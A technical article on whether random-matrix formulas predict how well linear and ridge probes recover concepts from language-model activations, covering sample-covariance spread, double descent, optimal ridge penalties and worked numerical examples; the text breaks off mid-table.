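# Do random-matrix formulas predict how well linear probes recover concepts from model activations?

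## Linear probes and the problem of having as many dimensions as labels

A linear probe is a linear regression or linear classifier fit on a neural network's activations to read out a concept, such as whether a statement is true or in which year a historical figure died. Training changes only the probe, not the network. Researchers first used probes to find out what information each layer of a network represents linearly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how developers have since adapted them into safety monitors that check language models for high-stakes requests and deceptive intent.

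A probe has one weight for each dimension of the activation, and researchers often have about as many dimensions as labelled examples, or more. Standard statistical formulas assume far more examples than dimensions. Random-matrix theory, which studies large matrices with random entries, does not need that assumption and gives exact error formulas for linear estimators on idealised data. Activations of trained networks are not idealised data, so whether the formulas predict how well a probe recovers a concept has to be tested on real activations.

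### What a probe is and how to fit one

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation's length p depends on the architecture and ranges from a few hundred in small networks to several thousand in large language models. To get one activation per sentence, researchers usually take the vector at the last token, because the model has processed the whole sentence by then.

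Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a typical recipe in *RAPTOR*. They run the model on n labelled sentences and save the activations of one layer. They rescale each coordinate to mean zero and unit variance, fit a penalised linear classifier at many penalty strengths, keep the strength that does best on a validation split, and refit. They repeat this for every layer.

When the label is a number rather than a yes or no, the usual tool is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, uses it to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. Write $x_i$ for the i-th activation and $y_i$ for its label. Ridge regression of strength λ picks the weights β that minimise

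$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 + \lambda\|\beta\|^2,$$

and the minimiser has a closed form:

$$\hat\beta = (\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i y_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the sample covariance. It estimates the population covariance Σ, the second-moment matrix that infinitely many activations would give.

The ratio of p to n varies greatly between studies. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) train the same kind of probe on anywhere from 32 to a million labels. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses about 1,200 statements for most of its types of truth, and the main set in the pain study that Barenholtz re-examines has 200 sentences.

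| What the probe reads out | Model | p | Labelled examples n | p/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement (Wu and Wei), smallest set | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 32 | 112 |
| Truth of a statement (Wu and Wei), largest set | Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 1,000,000 | 0.004 |
| One type of truth (Ying and colleagues) | Llama-3.3-70B | 8,192 | about 1,200 | about 7 |
| Coordinates of places (Barenholtz) | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 39,585 | 0.1 |

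### Why the training error misleads

To speak of a probe's error one needs a model of the labels. The standard one is $y = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon$, where β is the concept direction (the weight vector that best predicts the concept in the population) and ε is noise of variance σ² that no linear probe can remove. The excess risk of a fitted probe is its mean squared error on new data beyond that noise:

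$$\mathbb E\big[(x^\top\hat\beta - x^\top\beta)^2\big] = (\hat\beta-\beta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\beta-\beta).$$

Classical statistics holds p fixed and lets n grow. The sample covariance then converges to Σ, and the excess risk of plain least squares (λ = 0) is close to σ²p/n. In the proportional regime, p and n both go to infinity while p/n tends to a constant. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) explains that the sample covariance does not converge to Σ in this regime. Each entry of $\hat\Sigma$ is still within roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of its true value, but the small errors across all p² entries combine to make $\hat\Sigma$ overstate the variance in some directions and understate it in others.

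If the true variance of the activations is 1 in every direction and there are four times as many examples as dimensions, the eigenvalues of $\hat\Sigma$, which estimate the variance along its own principal directions, spread from 0.25 to 2.25. Adding examples does not narrow this spread if the number of dimensions p grows in proportion to the number of examples n. Once p exceeds n, at least p − n of the eigenvalues are exactly zero, whatever Σ is. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) had activations with several thousand dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, so their covariance matrix had no inverse and they had to add a multiple of the identity before they could use it.

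The damage shows in the gap between training error and test error. Least squares with p weights can absorb a fraction p/n of the noise in the training labels, so the training error averages σ²(1 − p/n). On new activations those absorbed errors come back, multiplied by however badly the inverse of $\hat\Sigma$ misjudges Σ. For Gaussian activations with n > p + 1 the average test error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), and Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, write the gap between the two as

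$$\sigma^2\left(\frac pn+\frac p{n-p-1}\right).$$

Neither Σ nor β appears in it. Here is what the formulas give for p = 3,584, the size of a Qwen2.5-7B activation, with errors in multiples of σ²:

| Labels n | p/n | Training error | Test error | Classical estimate of test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 1.004 | 1.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.036 | 0.964 | 1.037 | 1.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.358 | 0.642 | 1.559 | 1.358 |
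| 4,000 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 9.636 | 1.896 |

At a hundred thousand labels nobody needs random-matrix theory. At four thousand the training error looks superb, the true error is over ninety times larger, and the classical estimate misses it by a factor of five. (The blow-up near p = n is the peak of the "double descent" curve, and a well-chosen λ flattens most of it.)

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) separates the error on fresh labels for the training inputs from the error on new inputs. Liao and Mahoney show that for least squares with n > p, the classical formula, σ²p/n, correctly gives the excess risk on the training inputs in both regimes. Only the error on new inputs differs from the formula, and probes are always used on new inputs.

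When p exceeds n, least squares can generally fit every training label exactly, so the training error is zero for good and bad probes alike. Classifiers behave similarly. Gao and colleagues tested 168 combinations of layer and dataset and found that a linear classifier could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of them (90.5%). Some fits gave convergence warnings, so they treat the count as a diagnostic. On their dataset "Common", the training examples were perfectly separable at 24 of 28 layers, yet their probes' accuracy on new examples, averaged over layers, was only 69 to 74% across six models.

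### Predicting the label or finding the direction

"Recovering a concept" can mean predicting its label on new data, which the excess risk measures. It can also mean finding the concept direction, for which the natural measure is the cosine between $\hat\beta$ and β. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A probe can do well on one measure and badly on the other, because only the excess risk weights errors by Σ.

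A probe can predict almost perfectly while estimating the true direction very poorly. Suppose the activations have variance 1 along the first axis and 0.0001 along the second, with no correlation, and the true weights are (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 10) has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the true weights, but its excess risk is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, which is 1% of the signal's variance.

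Real activations are lopsided in this way. Ying and colleagues estimate that their 8,192-dimensional data have an effective dimension below 100. They compared pairs of probes trained on different kinds of truthfulness. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes' weights explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a cosine that weights directions by the covariance of the test data explained 98%.

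Monitoring needs only accurate predictions. If activations hardly vary along some direction, an error in the probe's weights there rarely changes a score, and whoever runs the monitor can ignore it. Steering needs an accurate direction, because it adds a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, to push the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. Any error in the direction is added too, including errors that never affected a prediction. Interpretation also needs an accurate direction to support claims that two concepts share a direction or that a model has a single "truth direction".

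Even a perfectly estimated concept direction may not be the right one for steering. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) points out that when a second feature lies at an oblique angle to truth, logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference, and so misses the direction along which truth varies. The difference between the mean true and mean false activations avoids this tilt. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it out can be almost perpendicular, unless the lengths of both vectors are bounded. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions for steering and probing in three language models, with steering strengths matched for their side effects on neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that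 worked best for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A probe that detects a concept well may also give no control over it. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of hallucination probes, steering failed to correct the errors in all seven models.

What prediction can show about a network is also limited. A low test error means that the information is linearly available, and the formulas cover only that. Barenholtz replaced the activations with static word vectors, which record only which words tend to occur together. These vectors accounted for 50 to 59% of the variance in place coordinates, compared with 88 to 91% reported for probes on Llama-2.

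### Squared error, accuracy and AUROC

The cleanest theory is about squared error, and most concept probes do not minimise squared error. They are logistic. With labels coded as ±1, a logistic probe minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\big)+\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2 .$$

Gao and colleagues fit an L2-regularised logistic regression, and so do Wu and Wei for their last-token probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the same objective as Gao and colleagues, except for a factor in the penalty. The minimiser has no closed form, so the theory gives a system of equations to solve numerically instead of an explicit formula.

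The measures of performance also differ. Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe puts on the correct side of its threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and Wei define probe error as 1 − AUROC. Multiplying a probe's weights by ten can greatly increase its squared error but leaves its AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the examples. A correct formula for excess risk therefore does not by itself predict the measure most papers report.

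The gap is narrower than it looks. Suppose one ignores the mismatch and runs ridge regression, with an intercept, on labels coded 0 and 1. A short calculation shows that the weights point along $(\hat\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\hat\mu$, where $\hat\Sigma_W$ is the sample covariance within the classes and $\Delta\hat\mu$ the difference of the class means. That is exactly the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker use as probes. If the two classes are Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma_W$ and true mean difference Δμ, a probe with weights w has

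$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w}}\right),$$

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The ingredients are the same kind of averages over Σ that random-matrix theory computes for squared error. But the conversion leans on the Gaussian assumption, and it covers ridge probes, not logistic ones.

### Three standards for a successful prediction

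The claim that a formula predicts a probe's performance can be weak or very strong. In its weakest form, it means that measured and predicted error rise and fall together as n, p or λ changes, even if the numbers disagree. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula when the trend is only that more labels help, since any sensible theory predicts that. It is stronger evidence when the predicted trend is unexpected, for instance that extra labels make an unpenalised probe worse as n approaches p, or that performance depends on p/n and hardly on the size of n.

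A stricter standard requires the formula to predict the measured error when the population quantities are known. Researchers can test this by estimating Σ, the concept direction and the noise from a pool of examples much larger than n, then comparing the formula's result with the measured error without fitting any constants. A match would show that activations are close enough to the idealised data for the mathematics to apply. It would not help anyone plan a probe, because a person who already knows the concept direction doesn't need one.

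The strictest standard is to forecast a probe's performance using only what a practitioner has, a modest set of labels and a model to run. Wu and Wei say safety teams need this because they cannot tell how many labels are enough without training many probes. Σ is easy to estimate because it involves no labels, so a team can run the model on as much unlabelled text as it likes. The concept direction and the noise level are harder to estimate because information about them comes only from the labels, which are scarce, and in the proportional regime n labels are too few to estimate p weights precisely.

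## Uncorrelated features and the exact error formula

The random-matrix formula for a probe's error is simplest when each activation has p independent coordinates with mean zero and variance one, so that the population covariance Σ is the identity matrix. The label is again $y=x^\top\beta+\varepsilon$ with noise variance σ², and the concept direction β has squared length r². The signal $x^\top\beta$ then has variance r², which is also the excess risk of always predicting zero.

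When Σ is the identity, the excess risk is $\|\hat\beta-\beta\|^2$. The activations vary equally in every direction, so every error in the weights increases the risk on new data, and the orientation of β does not matter. The formulas below depend only on r², σ² and the ratio p/n, written as γ.

Several groups worked out this case. In the lecture *Overparametrized models*, Montanari (2025) credits Dicker, Advani and Saxe, and the two papers that give the formulas in their most usable form. *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) covers ridge regression. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) focuses on probes with no penalty and more dimensions than labels.

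### How far the sample eigenvalues spread

All the true eigenvalues are 1, so one might hope that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance $\hat\Sigma$ are close to 1 as well. In 1967 the mathematicians Marchenko and Pastur found how far off they are. As p and n grow with p/n tending to γ, the histogram of sample eigenvalues converges to the density

$$f(s)=\frac{\sqrt{(s_+-s)(s-s_-)}}{2\pi\gamma s},\qquad s_\pm=(1\pm\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

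between the edges $s_-$ and $s_+$, and to zero outside them. If γ exceeds 1, a further fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues sits at exactly zero. The coordinates need not be Gaussian: independent coin flips worth +1 or −1 give the same density.

At γ = 0.5, with two examples per dimension, the edges are 0.086 and 2.91. The eigenvalues still average 1, but the largest is 34 times the smallest and the density is highest near 0.17. The spread shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows. With a hundred examples per dimension, or 409,600 examples for an activation of length 4,096, the eigenvalues still run from 0.81 to 1.21.

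Calculating a probe's error does not require the whole density. It requires averages of 1/(s + λ) over the sample eigenvalues s, and the function that collects these averages is the Stieltjes transform:

$$m(-\lambda)=\lim\frac1p\operatorname{tr}\,(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}.$$

Liao and Mahoney point out that taking the trace discards all information about the eigenvectors, on which test error generally depends. Here the trace is enough because the sample eigenvectors have no systematic relation to β.

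A short argument gives m. Write $Q=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$, so that $Q\hat\Sigma+\lambda Q=I$. Taking traces and dividing by p gives

$$\frac1p\operatorname{tr}(Q\hat\Sigma)+\lambda m=1.$$

The first trace is the sum of $x_i^\top Qx_i/n$ over the examples. Each term is awkward because example i also went into Q. Removing it, with a standard identity for changing a matrix by one example, gives

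$$\frac{x_i^\top Qx_i}{n}=\frac{a_i}{1+a_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{x_i^\top Q_{-i}\,x_i}{n},$$

where $Q_{-i}$ comes from the other n − 1 examples and is independent of $x_i$. When a long vector has independent unit-variance coordinates, $x^\top Ax$ is very close to the trace of A for any fixed, well-behaved matrix A. So every $a_i$ is close to γm, and the equation becomes

$$\lambda m+\frac{m}{1+\gamma m}=1.$$

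This is a quadratic in m, and its positive root is the formula that Dobriban and Wager quote:

$$m(-\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{u^2+4\gamma\lambda}-u}{2\gamma\lambda},\qquad u=1-\gamma+\lambda.$$

### The error without a penalty

Start with more labels than dimensions. Plain least squares misses the concept direction by

$$\hat\beta-\beta=\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i ,$$

and averaging the squared length over the noise gives $(\sigma^2/n)\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. That is σ²γ times the average of 1/s. Setting λ = 0 in the equation for m shows that this average is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5 it equals 2, although the eigenvalues themselves average 1, because the small ones dominate an average of inverses. The excess risk is therefore the classical σ²p/n multiplied by 1/(1 − p/n). Hastie and colleagues note that this half of the result holds for correlated activations too, provided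 that Σ has no eigenvalues near zero.

With fewer labels than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training labels exactly. The usual choice is the shortest, called the minimum-norm solution. Ridge regression converges to this solution as λ goes to zero, and so does gradient descent on the squared error when started from zero weights.

This solution makes two kinds of error. The first comes from having seen too few directions. The n training activations span an n-dimensional subspace, and the minimum-norm weights cannot leave it. A random subspace of that size contains on average a fraction n/p of β's squared length, so the probe loses the remaining r²(1 − n/p) even when the labels have no noise. The second error comes from fitting the noise, and the earlier calculation covers it with the roles of n and p exchanged: p "examples" in n dimensions. It adds σ²/(p/n − 1). Together,

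$$\text{excess risk}\;\to\;\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } p<n,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1\gamma\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } p>n.\end{cases}$$

### Why the error peaks at p = n

Both expressions go to infinity as p/n approaches 1. As the number of labels n grows, the error of an unpenalised probe can fall, rise to a peak at n = p, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent.

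Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak by how many weight vectors fit the noisy labels exactly. When n is far below p, many do, and some of them are short. At n = p only one does, and it has to be very long to match the noise in every label. When n exceeds p, no weight vector can fit all the labels, and the noise begins to average out.

Just below the peak, the weights get so long because a new activation lies almost entirely in the span of the earlier ones. With 4,000 labels in 4,096 dimensions, a new activation has a squared length of about 4,096, of which only about 96 lies outside that span. The probe must put a large weight on this small remainder to fit the new label exactly, including its noise. The same effect appears in the eigenvalues, whose lower edge $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ reaches zero at the peak.

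Nakkiran simulated the whole curve with p = 1,000 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 50 trials at each number of labels, and the results closely matched the formulas. A formula for the limit doesn't show whether the rise would be visible in a single data set. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the risk fluctuates around its limit, so one can compare confidence intervals for the risk at two sample sizes.

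In the usual picture of double descent, a growing model's error follows a U before the peak, falling as the model gains useful features and then rising as it overfits. Bach (2024), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Double Descent for Linear Regression with Random Projections*, points out that models with uncorrelated, equal-variance features are too simple to produce the U-shaped part of this curve. In the formula above, the error only rises as p goes from zero to n.

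### The best ridge penalty

Ridge regression adds λ to every sample eigenvalue before inverting, so no eigenvalue can cause an explosion by being close to zero. Substituting the label model into the ridge solution gives

$$\hat\beta-\beta=-\lambda Q\beta+Q\,\frac1n\sum_i x_i\varepsilon_i .$$

The first term is the price of shrinking the weights and the second is the noise that gets through. In squared length, averaged over the noise, a sample direction with eigenvalue s contributes

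$$\frac{(r^2/p)\,\lambda^2+(\sigma^2/n)\,s}{(s+\lambda)^2}.$$

Here r²/p is the share of β's squared length that falls on a typical direction. Summing over all directions and writing the sums in terms of m gives the limiting risk for any λ:

$$r^2\lambda^2 m'(-\lambda)+\sigma^2\gamma\,\big(m(-\lambda)-\lambda m'(-\lambda)\big).$$

Finding the best λ looks like a compromise between directions with large and small eigenvalues, but no compromise is necessary. Differentiate one direction's contribution with respect to λ and the result is proportional to $s\,(\lambda r^2/p-\sigma^2/n)$. For every positive s it vanishes at the same penalty,

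$$\lambda^*=\frac{\sigma^2\,(p/n)}{r^2}.$$

At that penalty the terms with m′ cancel and the excess risk is $\sigma^2(p/n)\,m(-\lambda^*)$. Inserting the formula for m gives an expression simple enough for a pocket calculator:

$$\frac12\left[D+\sqrt{D^2+4r^2\sigma^2}\,\right],\qquad D=r^2\left(1-\frac np\right)-\sigma^2 .$$

This expression is finite at n = p and falls steadily as n grows. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove the corresponding result for any finite n and p. With uncorrelated Gaussian features and any β, an extra label never raises the expected error of optimally tuned ridge. They add the penalty to the sum of squared errors, whereas λ here is added to their mean, so their best penalty is pσ²/r² regardless of the number of labels. Adding an example therefore doesn't change the penalty, and it cannot decrease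 any eigenvalue of the unnormalised matrix $\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. Each direction's contribution to the error decreases as its eigenvalue increases, so the total error cannot rise. The same is true of any fixed penalty larger than the best one.

The formula for λ* contains r² and σ², which are unknown when a researcher fits a probe. The researcher can instead choose λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each example from a probe fitted on all the others. Hastie and colleagues prove that the risk then converges to the same limit as with λ*, assuming that β has no preferred direction. The risk formula for the best penalty therefore also applies to probes tuned in this ordinary way, at least on data like these.

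### An example with 4,096 dimensions

Let p = 4,096, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, so the signal has four times the variance of the noise. Always predicting zero then gives an excess risk of 1. The cosines in the table follow from the same averages, and for the best ridge probe the cosine is $\sqrt{1-\text{excess risk}/r^2}$.

| Labels n | p/n | Excess risk, no penalty | Best λ | Excess risk, best ridge | Cosine with β, no penalty | Cosine with β, best ridge |
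|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 2,048 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 4,000 | 1.02 | 10.44 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| 4,500 | 0.91 | 2.53 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Without a penalty, the probe's error below the peak is lowest at 2,048 labels. With more labels, the error would stay above that level until about 5,460. Between 3,072 and 5,120 labels, the probe would do worse than predicting zero every time.

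Tuning the ridge penalty λ removes the peak. At 4,000 labels it cuts the excess risk from 10.44 to 0.40, and the risk in the best-ridge column falls with each increase in the number of labels. The tuning doesn't have to be precise. At n = p the best penalty gives 0.39, while one four times too large gives 0.49 and one four times too small gives 0.51. Tuning helps much less away from the peak. At ten labels per dimension the penalty hardly matters. It also hardly matters at 1,024 labels, but there it's because most of β lies outside the span of the training activations, and no choice of λ can recover that part.

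Ridge also shrinks the signal more when labels are limited. By Bach's formula for this case, a λ of 0.5 with 2,048 labels shrinks it as much as a penalty κ of about 1.78 would with unlimited labels.

The formulas are limits, but this matters little at this size. For Gaussian activations and 4,500 labels, the exact average for unpenalised least squares is 2.54, and the limiting formula gives 2.53. Dobriban and Wager found their limiting formulas accurate in simulations with correlated features and as few as 16 dimensions.

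The peak is the theory's most distinctive prediction, but it does not appear when λ is tuned, as it normally is in probing studies. Testing the shape of the curve on a real network therefore requires fitting probes with little or no penalty. With tuned probes, the test is whether the predicted and measured errors agree.

### Assumptions that trained networks break

The derivation of m assumed that the p coordinates of an activation are independent, which is stronger than uncorrelated. A network computes all of them from the same input, so they are dependent. However, Hastie and colleagues also analysed a one-layer network with random weights, which computes p dependent outputs from a different number of Gaussian inputs. If the nonlinearity leaves those outputs nearly uncorrelated, the unpenalised risk converges to the same limit as before. But the weights in that network are random, and they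 note that the features in their models "are not learned, but observed", and that learning them could change the behaviour.

The label model is also too simple. If the label depends partly on things that are independent of the activation, Hastie and colleagues show that the formulas can count that part as additional noise. Yes-or-no labels are harder to handle because the variance of their noise depends on the input. A clear case has a nearly certain label, while a borderline case does not. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed an example, with non-Gaussian inputs and noise that varies with the input, in which even optimally tuned ridge regression gets worse with more data. The example is artificial and does not show that concept probes behave this way, but it does show that the guarantee that more data will not hurt can fail under those conditions.

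The assumption that most affects the predictions is that activations vary equally in every direction. Gao and colleagues rescale each coordinate to unit variance before fitting, but the coordinates remain correlated, so the variance still differs between directions. If it were equal, a ridge probe trained on n labels in p dimensions, with n < p, could explain at most n/p of the concept's variance, even with noiseless labels. For the 1,200 statements and 8,192 dimensions in the study by Ying and colleagues, that ceiling would be 15%. But they estimated that their activations have an effective dimension below 100, for which 1,200 labels are plenty.

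## Correlated features: how the spectrum and alignment set the error

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The principal directions are the eigenvectors $v_1,v_2,\dots$ of the population covariance Σ, and the variances along them are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, which make up the spectrum of Σ. (λ without a subscript is still the ridge penalty.) If $\beta_i$ is the component of the concept direction β along $v_i$, then direction i contributes $\lambda_i\beta_i^2$ to the variance of the concept's signal. Alignment is the way these contributions are spread over the principal directions.

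Dobriban and Wager allowed any Σ but drew β at random with no preferred direction, so their formula depends only on the spectrum, the signal strength, the noise and p/n. The more general formula below takes a specific β, so it can predict a good probe for one concept and a useless one for another from the same activations.

### Replacing the sample covariance with a fixed matrix

The training activations enter a ridge probe mainly through the random matrix $Q=(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}$. For large n,

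$$\lambda(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\;\approx\;\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1},\qquad\text{where κ solves}\quad 1=\frac\lambda\kappa+\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\kappa+\lambda_i}.$$

The fixed matrix on the right is a deterministic equivalent of the random one on the left. *Ridge Regression* (2019) explains that ≈ here means that when the difference between the two matrices is multiplied by any fixed matrix whose singular values have a bounded sum, the trace of the product tends to zero. This covers averages such as $\beta^\top Q\beta$, but it does not justify squaring both sides.

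The derivation extends the argument for uncorrelated features. Start from $\hat\Sigma Q+\lambda Q=I$. The first term is the average of $x_ix_i^\top Q$ over the examples, and removing example i from Q turns it into $x_ix_i^\top Q_{-i}/(1+a_i)$, with $a_i=x_i^\top Q_{-i}x_i/n$ as before. For long activations every $a_i$ is close to the same number, $a=\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma Q)$. Since $x_i$ is independent of $Q_{-i}$, the factor $x_ix_i^\top$ averages to Σ. So

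$$\frac{\Sigma Q}{1+a}+\lambda Q\approx I,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lambda Q\approx\kappa(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\quad\text{with }\kappa=\lambda(1+a).$$

Putting this Q back into the definition of a gives the equation for κ.

The number κ is the effective regularisation, the penalty that would shrink the signal by the same amount if labels were unlimited. As the number of labels grows, the sum in its equation vanishes and κ falls to λ. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, describe κ as the ridge penalty multiplied by a factor that depends on the sampling noise, and use that factor to explain double descent.

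κ also works as a threshold. The ratio $\lambda_i/(\kappa+\lambda_i)$ is near 1 for a direction whose variance is far above κ and near 0 for one far below it, so the sum roughly counts the directions above κ. The equation keeps this count from exceeding n.

### The error formula

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, describe a much simpler estimation problem with the same predicted test error. In it, each component of β is estimated separately:

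$$\hat\beta_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\kappa+\lambda_i}\,\beta_i+\frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}{\kappa+\lambda_i}\sqrt{\frac En}\;g_i .$$

The $g_i$ are independent standard normal variables, and E is the total test error, which is the excess risk plus the label noise σ². The noise term contains E instead of σ² because, roughly, the probe's errors along all the other directions act like extra label noise. Cheng and Montanari warn that the obvious way to make this intuition precise is insufficient, and their proof uses a different approach.

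The excess risk is the average of $\sum_i\lambda_i(\hat\beta_i-\beta_i)^2$. Adding σ² gives an equation with E on both sides:

$$E=\sigma^2+\sum_i\frac{\kappa^2\lambda_i\beta_i^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}+\frac En\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}.$$

Solving for E gives the general formula:

$$E=\frac{\kappa^2\,\beta^\top(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}\beta+\sigma^2}{1-\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}} .$$

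The noise part also follows from the deterministic equivalent alone. Label noise adds $\frac{\sigma^2}n\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\hat\Sigma Q^2)$ to the excess risk. Since $\hat\Sigma Q^2$ is the derivative of λQ with respect to λ, we can differentiate the deterministic equivalent of λQ, as in the proofs of *Mitigating multiple descents* (2022). The trace $\frac1n\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma\lambda Q)$ is close to κ − λ, so the noise adds about σ²(dκ/dλ − 1), where dκ/dλ equals one over the denominator of E.

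The first term of the numerator is the signal variance the probe misses. Along direction i, the probe misses a share $(\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda_i))^2$ of that variance, which is close to 0 when $\lambda_i$ is much larger than κ and close to 1 when it is much smaller. The second term is the label noise.

The denominator inflates both. Its sum is a stricter count of the directions that the probe fits, and dividing by n gives fitted directions per label. At half a direction per label, the total error is twice the numerator. The missed signal is inflated in the same way as the noise, and Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, show that the two are interchangeable: label noise has the same effect as a signal along one extra direction of vanishing variance. They call the formula the "omniscient risk estimate", because it needs the unknown Σ and β. (Estimating the error from training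 data is a separate problem.)

When Σ is the identity and λ goes to 0, κ goes to 0 for p < n and to p/n − 1 for p > n, and the formula reduces to the two expressions for uncorrelated features.

Having the concept lie in a few high-variance directions also removes the 15% ceiling on the share of its variance that a probe could recover from 1,200 labels in 8,192 dimensions if all variances were equal. Suppose that 100 directions have variance 1 and contain the whole concept, while the other 8,092 have variance 0.001. With no penalty and noiseless labels, κ is 0.0064 and the probe misses 0.005% of the concept's variance. If the label noise has a quarter of the signal variance, the excess risk is 6.5% of the signal variance.

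### Two variance levels, worked through

Take p/n = 2 and λ = 0.1. A tenth of the directions have variance 10, and the rest have variance 0.1. The signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. The equation for κ is

$$1=\frac{0.1}\kappa+2\left(\frac{0.1\cdot10}{\kappa+10}+\frac{0.9\cdot0.1}{\kappa+0.1}\right),$$

which gives κ ≈ 0.290, between the two variances. The denominator of E is 0.693.

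If the concept lies entirely in the high-variance directions, the probe misses a share (0.290/10.290)² = 0.0008 of the signal. The total error is 0.2508/0.693 = 0.362 and the excess risk is 0.11. If the concept lies entirely in the low-variance directions, the missed share is (0.290/0.390)² = 0.553 and the total error is 1.159. The excess risk is then 0.91, only slightly better than the 1 from always predicting zero. Only the concept's direction differs between the two cases, since the activations, penalty, signal strength and noise are the same.

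To find how well the probe recovers the direction, take the simplified problem again and compare the fitted weights with the true ones. The cosine is

$$\cos(\hat\beta,\beta)=\frac{\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\kappa+\lambda_i}\beta_i^2}{\|\beta\|\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}\beta_i^2+\frac En\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}}} .$$

Differentiating the deterministic equivalent gives the same length for the fitted weights. In the example, the probe for the concept in the high-variance directions predicts better but recovers its concept's direction less accurately, with a cosine of 0.42 compared with 0.57 for the other concept.

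The reversal comes from the lengths of the weight vectors. A concept in the high-variance directions needs weights of length only 0.32 to produce a signal of variance 1. The probe recovers almost all of that length (0.31), but it also picks up noise of length 0.66, over 98% of it (in squared length) in the low-variance directions. Noise there does little harm to predictions, but it lowers the cosine as much as noise in any other direction. A concept in the low-variance directions needs weights ten times as long, 3.16. The probe shrinks them to 0.81, which makes its predictions poor, but the ratio of signal length to noise length is still higher (0.81 to 1.18, compared with 0.31 to 0.66).

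The reversal depends on the penalty, though, and λ = 0.1 is too small for the first concept. The table shows the results when λ is chosen to minimise each concept's excess risk and when λ grows without limit.

| Concept lies in | λ | κ | Excess risk | Cosine with β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high-variance directions | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| low-variance directions | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
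| high-variance directions | 0.73 (best) | 1.09 | 0.065 | 0.80 |
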